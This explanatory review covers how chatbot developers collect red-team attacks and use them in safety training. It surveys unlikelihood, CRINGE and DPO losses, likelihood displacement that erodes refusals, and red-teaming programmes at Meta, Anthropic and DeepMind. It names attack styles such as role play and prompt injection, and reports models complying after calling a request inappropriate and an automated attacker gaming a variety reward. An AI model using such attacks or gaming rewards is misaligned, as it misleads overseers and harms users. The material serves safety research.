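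Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 and screened its replies with a classifier trained on the attack data. In a statement after the launch, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) acknowledged that some replies had been offensive and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. But users left many inappropriate replies unflagged. When paid workers judged a sample of replies for *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, they found 1.1% inappropriate overall and 2.4% inappropriate in conversations with hostile users.

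The same work tested the classifier on labelled messages from the public site. It scored 80.5 on the workers' attacks but 51.4 on the public's conversations, partly because it had already removed the bad replies it could recognise. After retraining on some of the public data, it scored 98.4 on the rest. But retraining also lowered its score on the 2019 attacks from 86.2 to 78.7, even though those attacks were still in the training data.

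The researchers also returned to baked-in training, using conversations from the public site. When every altered example had the same canned reply, the bot began giving it to harmless messages too. It helped to vary the reply so that it mentioned the conversation's topic, and to train the bot not to change the subject in safe conversations. In the most hostile conversations, the share of replies rated safe by a classifier rose from 59.8% to 99.6%. But the same classifier had helped choose the training examples, so the bot may partly have learned to produce replies that this classifier labels safe.

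Researchers were still using the attack data in 2025. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that supplied it and two other datasets for building safety classifiers in eight languages. Each classifier's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen unsafe reply as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best entry scored 0.96 on the multilingual test. On a test of replies that broke the laws or customs of particular places, no system scored above 0.51.

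## How does a model learn from an example of what not to say?

Baked-in training replaces the offensive reply in the data, so the model is not directly corrected for producing it. Several other methods use the offensive reply in training, and they differ mainly in what they make more likely in its place.

Something has to become more likely, because probabilities add up to 1. A language model gives every word a score, s, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

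p(word) = exp(s of that word) ÷ [sum of exp(s) over all words].

Ordinary training on text the model should imitate uses the loss −log p for each word, where p is the probability the model assigns to that word and log is the natural logarithm. This loss falls to zero as p rises to 1.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, turned this loss around to stop models from repeating themselves. On average, 43% of the word sequences in an ordinary model's text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For an unwanted word with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

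−log(1 − p).

When the model gives the unwanted word a probability of 0.30, the loss is 0.36. At a probability of 0.05, the loss is 0.05. Training lowers the word's score in proportion to its probability, so the correction becomes small once the word is unlikely.

Lowering the unwanted word's probability from 0.30 to 0.05 frees 0.25 for other words. If training changed only the unwanted word's score, every other probability would grow by the same factor, 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. A synonym at 0.20 would rise to 0.27. The loss also raises the other words' scores, with the largest increases for words that were already likely, so a likely synonym could gain even more. Networks tend to treat similar words similarly, so the synonym may fall too, but the loss is equally low whether the synonym rises or falls.

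Welleck and colleagues had less reason to worry about this because they knew the correct word at each position and added the ordinary loss for it. They showed that when the two losses have equal weight, the correct word always gains probability, and the remaining words gain only if the unwanted word has a probability above one half. If the unwanted word has a probability of 0.30, the freed probability therefore goes to the correct word. A successful attack doesn't include a correct word, so the ordinary loss can't be added in the same way.

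Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the method to whole replies. They used the ordinary loss on acceptable replies and the unlikelihood loss on every word of unacceptable ones, which in their case were replies that contradicted something the speaker had already said. A setting, α, controlled the balance:

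total loss = loss on good replies + α × unlikelihood loss on bad replies.

The training data included about 110,000 contradictions. The table shows results on test examples from the same source. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so a high value means the model gives the text a low probability.

| Measure | One preceding sentence: before | After | Whole conversation: before | After |
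|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Neutral reply more probable than a contradiction | 18% | 78% | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Perplexity of ordinary chat | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

The method had little effect on ordinary chat, and the model learned more than a list of forbidden words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said he did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when he had said he did. But the effect on contradictions was much weaker when the model had a whole conversation to read. The figures measure the probability of sentences that Li and colleagues supplied, so they don't show what the model would write instead of a contradiction.

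### Pushing too hard

Training can instead minimise log p for the unwanted text, but this loss has no lower limit. Cutting p to a tenth always lowers the loss by another 2.3, however rare the text already is, so training keeps lowering p. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tried this while also raising the log probability of good replies. The resulting model's summaries consisted largely of the word "when". The paper calls the method unlikelihood, although its formula is not the one Welleck and colleagues used.

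A mathematical analysis in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) helps explain such failures. When training pushes down an output in this way, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other output was already most likely. This "squeezing effect" is stronger when the penalised output was unlikely to begin with. *SPS* (2026) derives a similar effect for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own outputs and training rewards or penalises them. A penalty therefore helps make a chatbot safer if its next most likely reply is a refusal, but may achieve very little if that reply is a reworded version of the harmful answer.

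### Contrasting a bad word with an alternative

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, gave each unwanted word a specific competitor. The method picks the competitor at random from the model's own most likely words at that position, leaving out the unwanted one and favouring the more probable candidates. If s_bad and s_alt are the two words' scores, the loss is

log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt)), which equals log(1 + p_bad ÷ p_alt).

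If the unwanted word has a probability of 0.30 and the alternative has 0.20, the loss is 0.92. Training lowers the unwanted word's score and raises the alternative's by the same amount. The alternative could still be a synonym of the unwanted word, because the model supplies it. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model good enough to suggest reasonable candidates.

Repeating the process dealt with some of the remaining bad replies. After training, the model wrote new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labelled them good or bad, and the model trained again on the enlarged set. If the model had replaced an unwanted word with a synonym, the classifier could now catch it. This resembles a break-and-fix round, except that nobody writes new attacks.

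Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot. Their training data included the Wikipedia comments, the 2019 attacks on a detector and the later attacks on chatbots. They then measured how often the model gave a safe reply to toxic Wikipedia comments:

| Method | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.4% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% |
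| Director, which adds a word-by-word classifier to the model | 95.2% |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% |

The model's replies in ordinary chat overlapped with human replies about as much as before. The classifier that scored the test had also labelled the new training replies for the repeated version, so the 99.9% partly reflects how well the model learned to score well on that classifier. The method also did better on a separate toxicity detector. The one-round result is a fairer comparison with unlikelihood, because neither version trained on the classifier's labels. It suggests that a named alternative helps, although Director did equally well without one. None of these figures come from people attacking the finished model.

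Repeating the process may also have tied the model more closely to its training topics. In a separate experiment, Adolphs and colleagues trained a chatbot on users' positive and negative ratings. On familiar topics, its replies overlapped more with good human replies after repeated rounds than after one round (18.0 against 17.5), but on new topics they overlapped less (17.8 against 18.4). Adolphs and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause.

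### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep bad text in the training data and label it as bad. In conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model then trains on everything with the ordinary loss:

−log p(tag and sentence, given the text so far).

When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the "good" tag. This method doesn't directly lower the probability of bad text. The model learns that such text follows the "bad" tag, and it can still write that text if something triggers it. BlenderBot 2.0 learned a similar marker, but wrote it after an unsafe reply instead of before a safe one.

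Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch in this way. For text written without a prompt, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, though the classifier that scored the text had also supplied the tags. The tagged model did at least as well as an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Deleting the bad documents also made the text safer, but it reduced the model's general ability more than tagging did in two of the three tasks studied.

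They also had another language model attack the trained models for ten rounds, starting from prompts people had written. Conditional training and deletion were the most robust overall. Unlikelihood training was the most robust against attempts to elicit toxic text but the least robust against attempts to extract personal information, and the model trained with it to avoid toxicity predicted words very badly. Every model gave worse replies as the attacks continued, and none had levelled off after ten rounds.

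The timing of the tags made a large difference. Korbak and colleagues also trained some models the ordinary way at first and added tags partway through. In the personal-information task, one of these models did as badly after one round of attacks as a model trained with tags from the start did after ten. This is discouraging for developers who collect attacks after a model has learned from raw internet text, though a result from such small models may not apply to large ones.

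### Learning from better and worse replies

Developers of larger models often collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and have a person or another model choose the better one. They can then fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and gives a single number, r. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build it by adding a small final layer to a language model. The loss for a pair is

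−log sigmoid(r_good − r_bad), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid turns the gap between the rewards into the probability that a judge would prefer the good reply. If the rewards are equal, this probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the good reply's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. The CRINGE loss has the same form, but it compares the scores of two words instead of the rewards of two replies.

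Pairing a bad reply with a better one gives a model more information than the bad reply alone. Suppose an attack gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. From that reply alone, the problem could be the dose, the name of the medicine or the presence of any medical information. A model that learns the wrong explanation may start refusing harmless questions about medicines. If the better reply names the same medicine and explains how to take it safely, the difference between the two replies points to the dose. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two replies' rewards, so anything that raises or lowers both rewards equally, such as a hostile prompt, cancels out.

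But a pair shows only which reply is better. Adolphs and colleagues note that a developer might want neither. If both are harmful, the reward model learns to prefer the less harmful one and gets no example of a safe reply.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. As Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the aim is to maximise the average of

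r − β × log[π(reply) ÷ π_ref(reply)],

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the pull toward that copy. The pull matters because the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it trained on. It also discourages the chatbot from giving one high-scoring reply to everything. Because the reward model can score replies that no person has labelled, a bad example can influence many others, for better or worse.

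The ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r ÷ β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a harmful reply was originally four times as likely as a refusal, and the refusal's reward is higher by 2. The refusal becomes 1.8 times as likely as the harmful reply when β is 1, and about 14 times as likely when β is 0.5. The harmful reply remains possible in both cases.

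### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

r = β × log[π(reply) ÷ π_ref(reply)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both replies and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts what remains into the pairwise loss:

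−log sigmoid(β × {log[π(good) ÷ π_ref(good)] − log[π(bad) ÷ π_ref(bad)]}).

At the start, π equals π_ref, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training then pushes the probability of the good reply up and that of the bad one down. Each pair has a weight that shrinks once the pair is in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues believe this weight prevents the kind of collapse that produced the repeated "when". In their tests on summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than existing methods.

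Because the loss depends on a difference, different outcomes can have the same loss. If β is 0.1, the loss is 0.55 when the good reply becomes twice as likely and the bad one falls to a tenth of its original probability. The loss is also 0.55 when the good reply becomes half as likely and the bad one falls to a fortieth of its original probability. In the second case, both replies have lost probability, and some other reply must have gained it.

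### When the good reply becomes less likely too

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The displacement is harmless if the probability moves to replies as good as the preferred one, but in the paper's experiments it often moved to replies with the opposite meaning.

They began with the simplest case they could construct, training each model on one prompt that gave a statement and asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed. They first trained three models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, to give the preferred answer, and then applied DPO. In the smallest model, training to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while forms of "Yes" became more likely. In the largest, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from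 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

A network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and has another such list for each word. To score a word, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. DPO moves h in the direction of the good word's list minus the bad word's list. If the words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including the part of the meaning that the developer wanted to keep.

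In a made-up example, each word has two numbers, the first for negative meaning and the second for emphasis. "No" is at (2, 1), "Never" at (2, 2) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), which contains no negative meaning. Moving h three steps in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 3 and that of "Never" by 6, and leaves "Yes" unchanged. If their probabilities were 85%, 10% and 5%, they become about 46%, 0.3% and 54%. "No" is now much more likely than "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

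Razin and colleagues then tested whether this could undo safety training. They took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two replies to each prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the replies, and a refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. When both replies were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. They trained the chatbots on 85% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

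The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so DPO was pushing one refusal down in favour of another, much as with "Never" and "No".

The proposed remedy is to remove pairs that are too similar. For each reply, Razin and colleagues add up the network's lists h over all positions, which gives G for the good reply and B for the bad one. Their similarity score is

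G·B − G·G,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A high score marks a pair likely to cause displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after an adjustment for length, prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again. Adding the ordinary loss on the preferred replies also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

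These were small models, and Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be harmless in general training, where DPO has worked well. But the result matters for training on attacks. A successful attack gives the developer a harmful reply that contrasts sharply with a refusal. As a model becomes safer, though, more prompts produce two refusals, so a developer who samples pairs automatically will collect more of the pairs that cause harmful displacement. Similar replies help a reward model isolate what was wrong, as described earlier, but with DPO their similarity can shift probability in the wrong direction.

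Choosing very different replies can also cause problems. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that safety pairs can teach the model to refuse by a shortcut if they are chosen without checking that the replies are natural for the model and fit the context. Its method draws pairs from the model's own replies and drops any prompt that yields no safe reply among the samples. This keeps the training examples natural, but the dropped prompts are likely to include the attacks that work most reliably. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute overfitting in safety training to the model understanding one reply in a pair better than the other. They adjust how much each reply counts in training and report better safety with little loss of general ability.

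### Negative, positive or paired feedback

Given these difficulties with pairs, some researchers have looked again at negative examples alone. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) presents a method that can learn from either kind of feedback by itself, and reports that learning is stable with only negative feedback. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that negative feedback is inherently better, because prohibitions are finite while preferences have no end point. It adds that people sometimes prefer flattering answers to correct ones, which corrupts positive feedback.

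Part of its evidence comes from mathematics, where a method that only penalised wrong solutions matched methods that also rewarded right ones. The squeezing effect suggests caution in applying this result to safety. Penalising mistakes works well if the model's other likely answers include the right one, which may be true of a model that can already solve many of the problems. But after a successful attack, the model's next most likely reply may be another version of the harmful answer.

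*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It trained models to disagree with statements describing bad traits, to agree with statements describing good ones, or to do both. Training on the bad traits alone gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. Adding the good traits left the attack success rate about the same but made the model less useful. "Negative" has a different meaning here, though, because the model learned a particular answer, disagreement, to give in place of the bad output. The result favours examples about bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that a model can learn safe replies just by making harmful ones less likely.

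## How do developers of large language models use human red teams?

Developers need examples of bad replies and better ones to fine-tune models and train reward models, and they get many of these from red teams. For the next model, they can turn a single attack into a prompt with an ideal answer, a comparison between two replies, an example for a safety classifier, or a test that every later version must pass.

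### From an attack to the next model

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes most of these steps for a family of chatbots with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Meta gave the annotators who wrote and labelled its data a list of risks, such as crime, hatred and unqualified medical advice. It also gave them a list of attack styles, such as false premises, misspelling, role play and languages other than English. The annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw unsafe replies, then wrote the reply the model should give to each one. Meta fine-tuned the model on these prompts and replies.

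After a few thousand examples, Meta stopped asking for written replies, because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Annotators still wrote the attacks, but now they compared several of the model's replies and chose the safest. Meta trained a safety reward model on their choices. It also reused the attacks as prompts for reinforcement learning, so one attack could produce many training examples, although no person had judged the new replies.

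For hard attacks, Meta also added an instruction to be safe and responsible before the prompt, which usually produced a better reply. It then trained the model to give that reply without the instruction, but only when the reward model scored it higher than the original reply.

Meta also ran separate red-team exercises. After each conversation, the red teamer recorded the type of risk and graded its severity on a five-point scale. Meta used the conversations to fine-tune models and train reward models, and also drew general lessons from them. For example, red teamers noticed that some models responded that a request was inappropriate and then fulfilled it. Meta removed this behavior from later versions.

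Developers can also put successful attacks into a regression test, which they run on each new version to check that a repair has worked and that later training hasn't undone it. The 2019 detector needed such a test because, after one round of retraining, it missed attacks that the previous version had caught. But if developers have also trained on the attacks in the test, a model may pass because it has learned those particular prompts. They need a new round of attacks to find out whether the repair works against other attacks too.

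### Anthropic's crowdworkers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in the United States try to make chatbots say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances to find a failure and gave the researchers a labelled pair of replies. Workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and rated their success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation.

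The researchers released 38,961 attacks, of which the workers considered about 35% successful. The targets were four kinds of model, each in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

| Kind of model | How it worked | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that saw one example conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same model, shown 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
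| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model passed on the two it judged least harmful | 3,981 |
| Reinforcement learning | The prompted model, trained to score well on the reward model | 7,871 |

The researchers trained the reward models on the 17,739 attacks against the largest prompted model. They assigned workers to models at random and did not tell the workers which kind of model they were attacking. All the results below therefore concern new attacks, although the attackers came from the same pool of workers and had the same instructions as those who supplied the training data.

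The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, by the workers' ratings. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because these models tended to give evasive answers. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers because the same prompting had reduced toxic replies in their earlier tests, which used a fixed set of prompts. They suggested that those prompts were less adversarial than the live attacks.

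The paper's best-known finding is that models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds did not. This finding is based on the reward model's scores, which reinforcement learning had trained the models to raise, so larger models may partly have become better at satisfying the reward model. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. By the reward model's scores, the largest model with reinforcement learning did as well as the largest with rejection sampling, but both still gave some very harmful replies.

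The workers' ratings have problems too. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and judged whether each attack had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The data also lacked some kinds of attack. While attacking the models informally, Anthropic's staff found that the model trained with reinforcement learning would produce offensive text when they asked it to play a malevolent character. The released data contained no attacks of this kind. The researchers also saw no requests for harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. The reward models could learn about these failures only indirectly, from other kinds of attack.

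### One rule at a time

DeepMind narrowed the attackers' task for its chatbot Sparrow, which had 70 billion parameters and could search the web for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, including bans on threats and on financial advice. Each attacker saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, then reported whether the chatbot had broken it.

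The researchers used these reports to train a classifier that reads a conversation together with a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke it. In a comparison based on 538 conversations, this classifier scored 0.85, while one that learned only whether a conversation was unsafe scored 0.77. Guessing would score 0.5. With half the training data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. People also agreed more about specific rules (0.53) than about harm in general (0.37).

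Attackers found more violations of a rule when they targeted it, but a list of rules can't cover every harm. When DeepMind asked people to look for harm in general, they found harms outside the specific rules in at least 19 of 566 conversations. A developer who used only targeted attacks would probably have missed some of these harms.

The researchers used attacks to train Sparrow in three ways. They trained the rule classifier on both successful and failed attacks. For supervised fine-tuning, they used Sparrow's good replies from conversations in which it had followed the rule, so even failed attacks provided training data. In reinforcement learning, they cut some of the attackers' conversations off at a random point and had Sparrow continue, so that it practiced replying in the middle of an attack. The reward combined the rule classifier's score with a prediction of which replies people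 would prefer.

The same two judgements helped choose Sparrow's replies in use. The system wrote eight candidates and picked the one with the highest value of

sigmoid(r − r_avg) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

Here r is the reply's predicted appeal, r_avg is the average appeal, and each f is the estimated probability that the reply keeps one of the n rules. A reply of average appeal that is certain to keep every rule scores 0.50. If there are 23 rules, a reply with r higher by 1 that is certain to keep 22 of them but has only a 1% chance of keeping the last scores 0.73 × 0.82, or about 0.60. The formula lowers the score for a likely violation, but a reply that is appealing enough can still score higher than one that keeps every rule.

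When the finished Sparrow faced new attacks, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations, far less often than the prompted model DeepMind started from. In tests of simpler versions, training only for replies that people preferred made rule-breaking more common. Adding either attack conversations or the rule classifier's reward to the training reduced it, and adding both worked best. But a language model wrote some of these attacks, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the human-written ones.

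Training did not help the model follow the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind had collected fewer attacks on these rules, partly to protect the attackers from distressing material. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was one cause. They also point out that web searches often turned up convincing support for a forbidden answer, which may have made these rules harder to teach.

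### Old and fresh attacks on Llama 2

Meta's red teams for Llama 2 included more than 350 employees, contractors and staff of outside firms, among them specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Over several months, they attacked each new version of the model that Meta released internally.

Meta measured how well its models resisted new attacks by counting the prompts per person per hour that drew a violating reply. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. An average red teamer went from finding a violation every 33 minutes to finding one about every 2 hours and 13 minutes.

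Meta also reran prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and a new version resisted 90% of them on average. The rate of fresh violations fell less, to a quarter of its earlier level, even over several rounds. One would expect this difference if some of the training fixed particular attacks without fixing the weakness behind them.

However, the two figures aren't directly comparable. A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so some attacks that worked once would have failed on a second try even without retraining. The hourly rate also depends on the attackers' speed and skill. The 2019 experiment could check whether attackers had become weaker because it kept testing the original detector, but an hourly rate for the newest model doesn't allow that check.

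In a separate experiment, Meta trained six versions of the model on different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, along with about 900,000 helpfulness examples. Versions trained on more safety data scored better on risky prompts, and the worst scores gradually disappeared. But the scores came from Meta's own safety reward model, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the red teamers' results.

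### Company practice in 2025 and 2026

The models in these three projects are now obsolete, but companies still employ people to attack their successors. OpenAI used human experts and outside testers for GPT-5.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that internal and external red teams had attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Another Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, included a section on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work. Google assigns red teaming to specialists in fields such as safety, policy and security. A Meta team that works on red teaming, preparedness and alignment helped write the company's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

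Developers may respond to a successful attack by adding a safeguard outside the model instead of retraining it. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a mitigation inside or outside the model, and tests again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company improved the safeguards around GPT-5.6 to cover more universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company put more effort into training the model itself.

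Anthropic has also trained classifiers on attacks. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the company trained the classifiers that guard Fable on "violative cyber exchanges" and on attacks by "internal automated red-teamers". The "violative cyber exchanges" could include conversations with human red teamers, but the phrase doesn't make clear who wrote them.

Google keeps some test results from its model developers. A separate group runs these tests, which Google calls assurance evaluations, under strict data controls and passes only general findings back for training. This stops a model from learning the test prompts, but it also prevents developers from training on the exact failures. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and filters outside the model as general mitigation methods. Meta's *Scaling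 How We Build and Test Advanced AI* describes safety-focused training and data filtering. Both descriptions are consistent with training on red-team attacks, but neither shows how many of the examples come from people.

Developers now automate much of the attacking. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. This figure doesn't measure the share of attacks that were automated, because an automated search may try a great many prompts for each success. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, mainly to find weaknesses to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to make the model more resistant to prompt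 injection.

Developers still use human-written attacks to test models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra replied more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some from human red teamers and others from ordinary use. OpenAI also tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, much as Meta reran old attacks on Llama 2.

The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rely heavily on automated attackers. In the fixed tests, language models wrote every prompt to get past GPT models, and OpenAI warns that older models can be expected to score lower as a result. This is a milder form of the selection effect that gave the 2019 detectors scores of zero. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI built those tests in the same way, the gap overstates how much Astra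 has improved against new attacks.

OpenAI has better evidence from attackers that it did not use in training. One of them wrote half the prompts in each fixed test. Others held longer conversations with the model and adapted to its answers. Astra resisted these better than earlier models did. They also appear to have been automated, so the results may not apply to human attackers.

Companies also withhold some of their findings. OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report that contains details attackers could use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that its safety results come from automated tests and "not human evaluation or red teaming". On 23 November 2026, the company's *Model cards* listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for the Carbon and Neon versions.

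In 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that Bankston, an AI governance expert, criticized the card for lacking details of red teaming. He thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to withhold the results until the model, then a preview, was available to all its users.

Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that companies have strong reasons not to share red-team findings, since the data is offensive and may embarrass them. But a company can publish its red teamers' success rate without revealing any of their attacks, as Meta did with Llama 2.

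## Who writes the attacks, and how does that shape the data?

Training data made from attacks reflects the attackers' habits. If most red teamers use the same few tricks, or avoid a subject because it upsets them, the model gets little training on other tricks or on that subject. Pay and instructions also affect what they try, and the people who label the model's replies decide which ones count as failures.

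### What workers learn to do

Xu and colleagues used logistic regression to study what helped workers draw unsafe replies from a chatbot. This method estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The table shows the results as multipliers of the odds, so 1.15 means the odds rise by 15%.

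| Factor | Unsafe bot reply, according to later checkers | Unsafe bot reply, according to the attacker | Unsafe message from the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 1.21 | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| Each further message in the conversation | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Each further task the worker did | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

Workers often began with profanity or obviously unsafe messages. Existing classifiers already caught these, so they added little to the training data. The researchers therefore wrote new instructions that suggested open questions about sensitive topics. Workers then sent fewer unsafe messages but drew more unsafe replies. The improvement was much larger according to the attackers' own labels than according to the checkers' labels, so the new instructions may also have changed what attackers counted as a failure.

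Workers were more likely to get an unsafe reply later in a conversation. If the effect was steady, the odds were about five times as high at the end of a 14-message conversation as at the bot's first reply. Xu and colleagues believe workers were learning the weaknesses of the particular bot they faced. But workers' messages also became more offensive as the conversation went on, and a bot that tends to copy and agree with its user might have become less safe even if the worker had learned nothing.

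Workers also improved from one task to the next, and the successful ones tended to stay. Even on their first task, workers who went on to do many more drew more unsafe replies than those who soon stopped. This makes collection efficient, but a few people can end up writing most of the data. In the Anthropic project that Ganguli and colleagues described, about 50 of roughly 300 workers wrote 80% of the attacks. The researchers checked that these workers had not distorted the comparison between models, but a model trained on the data still learns mostly from their ideas.

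### Paying for success

A bonus for each successful attack pays workers as much for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first. Suppose a familiar trick takes two minutes and works half the time, while a new idea takes ten minutes and works one time in ten. With a bonus of $1, a worker earns $15 an hour from the trick and 60 cents an hour from the new idea. The developer may already have dozens of examples of the trick and would learn more from the new idea, but the worker earns less by trying it.

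Paying per task can also encourage repetition. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and some workers reused one template, changing only a word or two each time. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) instead paid red teamers at Google DeepMind for their time, so that they had no reason to rush.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), which describes a dataset for training models to prioritize instructions according to who gave them, used a shared bounty. Each of 127 workers attacked ten combinations of a system and a task, each with a different type of task. On top of base pay, workers who succeeded against a combination shared a bounty of $30 for every worker assigned to it. The bounty was usually $510, which a lone winner would receive in full. This rewards workers for succeeding where others fail, although the winning attack may still use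 a method the developer knows.

Changing the target bot also helps, because a trick that works on one bot may fail on the next. Xu and colleagues used ten bots, but seven were versions of BlenderBot and produced 97% of the replies, so weaknesses common to those versions could still dominate the data. Having other people check the attackers' labels, as Xu and colleagues did, helps too, especially when attackers earn more for success, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it.

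Developers can reward attackers for variety, but attackers may find an easy way to fake it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded an automated attacker for variety, and it learned to make its attacks look different by adding arbitrary text. The researchers added a penalty for length and multiplied the rewards for success, variety and brevity, so that a score near zero on any of them would bring the total close to zero. People who earn a bonus for novelty could pad their attacks in the same way.

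### Assigned topics and open instructions

In STAR, each conversation came with randomly chosen instructions that specified which rule the red teamer should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and what sort of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target. The red teamer chose the topic but had to commit to it before starting. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations.

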